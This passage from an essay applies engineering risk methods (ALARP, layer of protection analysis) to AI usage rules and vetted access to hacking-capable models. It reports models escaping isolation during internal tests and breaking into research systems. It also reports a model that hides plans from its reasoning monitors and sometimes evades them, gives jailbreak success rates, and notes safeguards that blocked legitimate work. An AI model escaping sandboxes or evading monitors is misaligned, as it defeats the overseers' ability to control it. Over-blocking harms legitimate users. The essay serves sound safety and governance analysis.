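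Selection matters much less for the rule on human review. Hospitals have no malicious reason to break it, and an unreviewed dose at a hospital that breaks the rule is perhaps only somewhat more dangerous than an unreviewed dose at another hospital. If 95% of hospitals obeyed the rule, and somebody checked that they did, a credit not far below 95% might be fair.

### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide which safeguards earn credit. The first book on LOPA came out in 2001, and engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses, according to Process Improvement Institute's *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), a paper by the method's originators.

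The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *LOPA* explains that layer of protection analysis takes one cause and one consequence at a time. For example, suppose the level control on a tank fails once in ten years, an operator misses the high-level alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. If the two protections are independent, the tank overflows once in 10,000 years. The company compares that figure with the risk it will tolerate and adds layers of protection if the figure is too high.

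Multiplying the figures is valid only if the layers are separate and work, so engineers give credit only to layers that pass certain tests. According to Engineers Ireland, a professional body, a layer must be specific to the hazardous event, independent of the other safeguards, dependable and auditable. Guidance from Purdue University also requires each layer to reduce the risk at least tenfold and to be independent of the initiating event.

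A ban on weapons work is specific enough, since it names the hazard, but it isn't independent of the initiating event. That event is a person deciding to break the policy, so the policy has already failed and can't also count as protection against the harm. Under Purdue's guidance for plants, engineers likewise may not claim credit for equipment in a control loop if that loop's failure started the event.

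To be dependable, the ban would have to remove at least 90% of the hazard, and the counts of banned accounts that developers publish don't show what share it removes. The ban is also hard to audit. A developer can plant test breaches to check its enforcement staff, but to test whether the ban deters misuse, it would have to find people who would have misused the model and didn't.

A more basic objection is that, under Purdue's guidance, layers act after the initiating event has occurred and do not prevent it. A usage rule works, if at all, by discouraging people from trying, so its effect belongs in the estimate of how often they try. LOPA therefore leads to the same conclusion as the problem with N, which is that the analysis should count the attempts that occur under the rule and give the rule no further credit.

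Written instructions at plants get similar treatment. Purdue's guidance doesn't count training or preventive maintenance as protection layers. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) treats procedures as one influence on how often people make mistakes, and sets 95% as the minimum accuracy for a procedure to help much. A clear usage policy may likewise reduce honest mistakes. But a policy on a website is more like a warning sign on the tank than the shut-off, and the sign would fail the four tests because it does nothing when the level rises.

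LOPA can give credit for human action, but only for a defined response. Purdue's guidance counts an operator as a layer if an alarm sounds, someone is always there to hear it, and that person has procedures and training for responding. The guidance also warns against taking credit for the operator more than once, so a developer couldn't count a user's contract and stated purpose as two layers.

By convention, LOPA gives a usage rule zero credit, which may be too harsh. The journal article *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* argues that ignoring a partly dependent layer is pessimistic, because the layer reduces the risk somewhat. That seems right for usage rules too. If a developer had good evidence that its rule removed 30% of the hazard, it could justifiably enter 0.3. In the invented case, that would not change the verdict. The developer could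 omit the safeguard only by claiming a reduction above 60%, which would need strong evidence.

### Engineered protection comes first

Even a usage rule whose effect had been measured would come late in an ALARP argument. ONR expects duty holders to eliminate a hazard if they can, then to reduce it, and only then to control it, preferably with engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a similar order in the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for use. Protection built into a product is likely to keep working, but guards can fail and users may not follow the information.

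The closest equivalent to inherently safe design for an AI model is keeping dangerous material out of its training data. Ziosi and colleagues report emerging evidence that this can robustly prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects, though it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Classifiers that block outputs correspond to guards. A usage policy is stronger than an instruction leaflet because the developer can close an account, but it is still closest to information for users, at the bottom of the hierarchy of controls.

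ONR wants duty holders to start with the safest option, consider partial measures and combinations, and record the reasons for their choice. A developer following that process would have to explain first why it hadn't filtered the data, and then why it hadn't added a classifier. Saying that its policy forbids the use would not answer either question, because that doesn't address what the safeguard would cost.

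ONR lets a safety case rely on an operator's action only if the operator has enough time and information, suitable training and, at an existing plant, written procedures that the licensee can be sure people follow. An AI developer can't meet those conditions for an anonymous user.

Even if every user obeyed every clause, the ALARP argument would still be incomplete. ONR tells its inspectors that keeping to operating limits isn't enough to make a risk ALARP. A virologist with permission to use the model could still act on a wrong answer and cause an accident, and the developer would have to ask what it could reasonably do about that.

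### ALARP in the AI literature

Recent writing on frontier AI safety cases rarely deals with ALARP in detail. Ziosi and colleagues list it among the established ways of deciding how much risk to accept, and say that most AI developers rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions when a model reaches them. A threshold shows that harm is possible, but it often leaves out outside factors, such as who is trying to cause the harm, so it gives a developer no way to estimate N or c.

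Ziosi and colleagues also report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and count this among the field's open problems. This is a serious gap for an ALARP argument, because nobody can weigh a safeguard against a misuse that nobody has identified.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers for a safety margin that, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, should allow for people getting around the precautions. For a usage rule, the developer would therefore claim less than its best estimate of c. If developers had to use a bounding figure where data are lacking, as American nuclear engineers do for instrument error, they would have to set an unmeasured c to zero.

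Feakins and colleagues note that if a deployment carries even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. They think ALARP eases this difficulty, because the person who owns the risk may go ahead once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. I don't think it does. If the loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no finite cost can be disproportionate. The developer has to put a finite value on the loss or make the argument without multiplying loss by probability.

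They list limits on who can use a model, along with guardrails on its behaviour, as ways to reduce risk. Such a limit could be an identity check or a line in a policy, and the two deserve very different credit. Their example, which doesn't involve a usage policy, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The developer can't remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback, adds further safety training because that method is imperfect, and documents the remaining risk.

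*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the test to neural networks and other complex models in safety-critical work. It defines model risk as the expected adverse impact from "incorrect or misused model outputs". "Misused" may be meant to describe an engineer misapplying a result rather than criminal use, but the definition counts misuse as part of the risk and makes no exception for uses the supplier has forbidden.

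Ziosi and colleagues doubt whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI, and they warn of a false sense of safety when risks are numerous or hard to model. They also consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for decisions with so much uncertainty. Those doubts apply to the invented case above, where h and L are guesses that could be wrong by a factor of 100, but they don't make it safer to guess c as well.

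### Deterrence, bans and imperfect filters

Usage rules presumably deter some companies and individuals, who stop when they learn that a use is forbidden. In the invented case, a rule that removed only 1% of the hazard would be worth £1 million a year, far more than it costs to write. ALARP would therefore require the developer to have the rule, but having it doesn't excuse the developer from adopting other safeguards.

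A developer that enters zero for c should still write its rules clearly and enforce them. ONR makes a similar point about licensees who assume that every human action fails, show that the plant's risk is still low, and conclude that they needn't analyse human error any further. It objects that this is not an ALARP argument, because it ignores reasonable ways to make people more reliable.

Rules also give developers grounds to ban people, and a developer can cite the broken clause if a banned user appeals or sues. But the reduction in risk comes from detecting the breach and closing the account. If the developer has already allowed for its monitoring in q, it can't count the bans again in c. The two can have very different effects. In Zhipu's campaign against Claude, c was close to zero, and only the lower q on Fable, the better-protected model, deterred the company.

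The hardest reply to answer is that all controls are imperfect, so it is unfair to single out rules. Filters do fail, and Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An error in q, the chance of getting past the safeguards, matters as much as an error in c. In the invented case with no credit for the rule, the verdict changes if the true q is 2% instead of 5%.

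But a developer can measure q roughly by paying people to attack its filters, counting how often they succeed, and repeating the test after each change. The estimate may be too low because paid testers may be less persistent than real attackers, so a careful developer would add a margin. Measuring c in the same way would require counting the people who wanted to misuse the model but did not make the request after reading the policy.

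## What would make an access restriction work as an operating limit?

Unlike a usage policy, an access restriction makes the developer's own servers block restricted requests, so the developer can test, time and tighten the restriction, much as a plant operator can with an automatic shutdown. The restriction could serve as an operating limit if the developer met seven conditions.

### Seven conditions

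To restrict access to a model that can find unknown software flaws and write exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system), a developer needs a risk scenario specific enough to produce a rule. "Hacking" is too vague. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two more specific scenarios. In one, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems with no human help. In the other, it plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI rates a model that can do either as Critical, and decided that GPT-6 Astra was the first to qualify. A rule that follows from these scenarios is that only verified defenders may use the model to write exploits for well-protected systems.

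The developer's systems must then enforce that rule. An identity check establishes who holds an account, and a block stops every account without permission from getting exploits. Without the block, the check would only help the developer identify who was responsible afterwards.

Attackers can still steal a verified account or disguise a request, so the developer has to plant test breaches to measure how often it catches them. If it borrowed the American nuclear standard for instrument error, it would have to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of breaches. That would take 59 test breaches, all of them caught. A system that catches exactly 95% of breaches would catch all 59 with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, and a worse system would be even less likely to. If the system missed one, the developer would need 93 tests in total to show the same thing. Because attackers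 adapt, it would also have to repeat the tests often and keep inventing new ones.

The developer can work backwards from the harm to find the longest acceptable response time, as engineers do for coolant temperature. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude's part in stealing one company's database took as little as two hours. Suppose (these figures are invented) that a reviewer takes 30 minutes to confirm an alert and a suspension takes one minute to reach every server. The software must raise the alert within 89 minutes of the start. A careful developer might set the limit at 60 minutes, in case the next attack is faster.

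If the software reduces the account's access as soon as it raises the alert, the reviewer's 30 minutes no longer delay the response. The developer can reasonably do this automatically if the reduction is partial, like running a reactor at lower power while a pump is out of service. OpenAI does something similar with accounts it assesses as higher risk, for which the model refuses a broader range of security requests. A wrongly flagged user loses some help with security work but keeps everything else.

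The developer would also have to report its test results and any serious breaches to a body outside the company. That body would need some power comparable to ONR's power to shut down a plant.

Finally, a developer should redo the analysis behind the restriction before changing either the restriction or the model. If the new model can attack better-protected systems, identity checks that were strict enough for the old one may be too lax.

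### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic finished a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it judged too good at hacking to sell to everyone. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to fix them.

Anthropic therefore gave access only to members of a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names partners that include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The scheme had nearly 50 partners at launch, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Membership was by invitation, and Anthropic mainly checked what kind of organisation each partner was and what software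 it maintained.

Anthropic published more about the model than about the restriction. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, ran to 244 pages, and that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling.

By September the company had built the restriction into the model's safeguards. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a personal guide, explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, which is on general sale, declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to a weaker Claude model. Mythos relaxes those safeguards for vetted organisations. The safeguards are closer to an operating limit than an invitation list is, because software applies them to each request.

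### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI began with a looser scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026. People doing security work could verify their identity, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only tier. In April, OpenAI planned to extend the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

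As the models improved, OpenAI added stricter levels. In August it divided its security project, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding exploitable flaws and testing fixes, to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). According to *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an entry in the software directory TrustList, a customer needs Red access and then a separate approval for this model. Red organisations must also make staff log in through one central system and prove their identity in more than one way, which makes a stolen password harder to use.

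OpenAI has named some of the organisations it gives access to, but not others. In April, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) presented the first organisations in its programme. In September, OpenAI gave Astra's full security abilities to a small group of testers that included the US government and companies from the programme, but it declined to name the companies (Fortune, 2026).

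OpenAI has published one figure relevant to enforcement. In tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. These figures measure only the models' own refusals, not detection across the whole service. OpenAI also has separate software that screens conversations and may stop some of the requests Astra didn't refuse.

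An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. But ten attempts from one account also give the monitoring system ten chances to detect the attack, provided it links them. OpenAI says this is why it now monitors more of a high-risk user's activity.

### Cloud resale

Many customers reach a model through a cloud company, and the developer's restriction then depends on that company applying it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic itself decided who got access. According to WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, a partner could use the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud only after Anthropic had approved it.

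With ordinary models, Anthropic relies much more on its contractual ban on unapproved resale, which resellers have evaded. OpenAI wants governments to close such gaps by law. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, organisations that offer models to the public, and users to secure the systems that each controls.

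The table compares the three arrangements with the seven conditions. "Not shown" marks a condition that a company may meet in private.

| Condition | Mythos Preview | OpenAI's vetted access | Resale of ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule derived from a named risk scenario | Partly | Yes, for Astra | No |
| Block or identity check | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Measured detection rate | Not shown | Refusal rate only | Not shown |
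| Longest response time | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Automatic reduction of access | Not shown | Yes, for accounts rated higher risk | Not shown |
| Report to an outside body | Only for severe incidents | Only for severe incidents | Only for severe incidents |
| No change without review | Not shown | Internal review | No |

The vetted programmes do best on conditions that a company can meet by writing software, and worst on those that would require it to publish a figure it might later miss.

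### A rule and a design feature

None of these restrictions works once a developer publishes a model's weights, so any limit on users after that has to be built into the model itself. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking skill kept rising during the later stages of training, though nobody at Moonshot had set out to teach it. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

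Moonshot then measured the effect by giving the model the source code and compiled program for software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, plus a short hint. The model had to exploit a recently disclosed flaw with the software's defences switched on. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3, the previous model, had solved 33.3%, and a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

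The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. How much this protects anyone depends on the attack. If exploits fail independently at those rates, an attacker who needs five in a row to work has a 35% chance of success, down from 61%. An attacker who has three flaws to choose from and needs only one exploit to work has a 99.3% chance, down from 99.9%.

A design feature has an advantage over a rule because nobody has to enforce it. This is true of both the shape of the columns at Tokaimura and Moonshot's cuts, which stay in every copy of the weights. But the columns prevented a chain reaction altogether, while the cuts only make an exploit somewhat less likely. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could presumably also train the skill back in. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a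 persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Moonshot defends its choice by saying that it did not want its release to push the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

An ALARP argument would need more than a comparison with competitors. Moonshot would have to explain why it stopped at 81% and show how much ordinary coding ability a deeper cut would have removed. It has, however, measured its safeguard with and without the change, which nobody has done for a usage rule. The evidence is weaker because Moonshot ran the test itself on its own benchmark.

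### What developers' frameworks rely on

OpenAI doesn't count its usage terms among its main protections. It describes its defence against cyber misuse as layers: a model trained to refuse, software that screens conversations, and investigators who detect and disrupt threats afterwards. Its summary of *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists model alignment, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Neither list includes usage terms, though OpenAI still requires vetted security users to follow them.

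OpenAI's strictest limits apply to its own research. In July 2026, during internal security tests with reduced safeguards, its models got past their isolation controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has also added 30-minute alerts, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

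These limits look a lot like a plant's. They follow from a known accident, software enforces them, and OpenAI has said how fast the system must act. Enforcement is much easier here than on customers' accounts, because OpenAI owns the computers and knows exactly what each job is supposed to do. But some of the same engineering would work on customers' accounts. OpenAI already stops a customer's task when its monitoring flags possible unauthorised activity by Astra.

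Monitoring can get worse as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore not hold for the next.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company won't deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This is a real review process, but everyone in it answers to the company. Unlike ALARP, the test also lets a developer stop reducing risk once it judges the risk sufficiently small.

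In September 2026 OpenAI said that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover training, so they don't address whether a safety case may leave out uses that are forbidden to customers.

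Outside reviewers have been unimpressed by developers' frameworks. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored companies on how well they managed risk. Anthropic came first with 35% and OpenAI second with 33%. These scores are old and cover risk management as a whole, not usage terms in particular.

OpenAI has since let four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). They would be well placed to stage test breaches and publish how many OpenAI caught.

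### What the rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a new frontier model's intended uses and any general conditions on its use when they release it. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no standard for how well a restriction on use has to work.

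A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Misuse counts only if it leads to very large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, so the Chinese espionage campaign probably wouldn't have qualified. SB 53 also requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is weaker than the rule for British nuclear licensees, who need ONR's consent before they change an approved limit.

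The European Union goes further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories promise safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act itself requires developers to record their usage policies in their technical documentation, which is a much lighter duty than making those policies work.

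OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. It has also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which it warns may define catastrophic risk differently. An engineer would want to know which definition each access restriction is supposed to satisfy.

The federal government has so far relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to set up a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will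 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company could use its January standards to set a detection rate and a response time for each access restriction. The White House's list of commitments contains no such figures, so a company could also set a standard that it already meets. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, though her company sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in strict rules about who may do them.

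### Costs and objections

A developer can't measure breaches without watching what people do. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra that involves outside tools, and it may limit what customers can do where it can't see their traffic. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* gives the example of customers who have arranged for OpenAI not to keep their data. A hospital or law firm with a duty of confidentiality may therefore have to choose between privacy and the most capable tools. Plant operators monitor their staff too, but those staff took a job on a hazardous site, and most chatbot users have done nothing similar.

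Restrictions also shut out people with good reasons to use the model. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that don't appear to involve security. Anthropic's first named partners for Mythos Preview were mostly large technology companies. The maintainer of a small but widely used program, or the only IT worker at a rural hospital, needs to find flaws as much as Apple does but is less likely to get an invitation. Independent researchers without access can't check the claims in the 244 pages they can read about a model.

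Perhaps the most serious objection is that a private company decides who may use a general tool. Anthropic chose which security firms would get Mythos Preview early, and those firms' competitors had to wait. OpenAI's position is more awkward because it regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so it has a reason to admit customers who pay well. A person who wants to run a reactor applies to a public regulator and can challenge its decision in court, whereas someone OpenAI or Anthropic turns away can do little except ask the company again.

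The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that handing the decision to the government would not remove the problem. It might be better for a public body to set the admission criteria and hear appeals while the developer runs the checks. Anthropic and the US government already share the reviewing for Anthropic's most sensitive security tier, but they haven't created an appeals body.

An access restriction's drawbacks may be easier to accept if it is temporary. OpenAI expects many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, to become widely available. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute estimates open models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Restricting one closed model may therefore give defenders about half a year to find and fix flaws before attackers can get similar help elsewhere. A safety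 case that relied on the restriction would need an expiry date, like EDF Energy's safety case for the Hunterston reactor, which allowed about six more months of operation.
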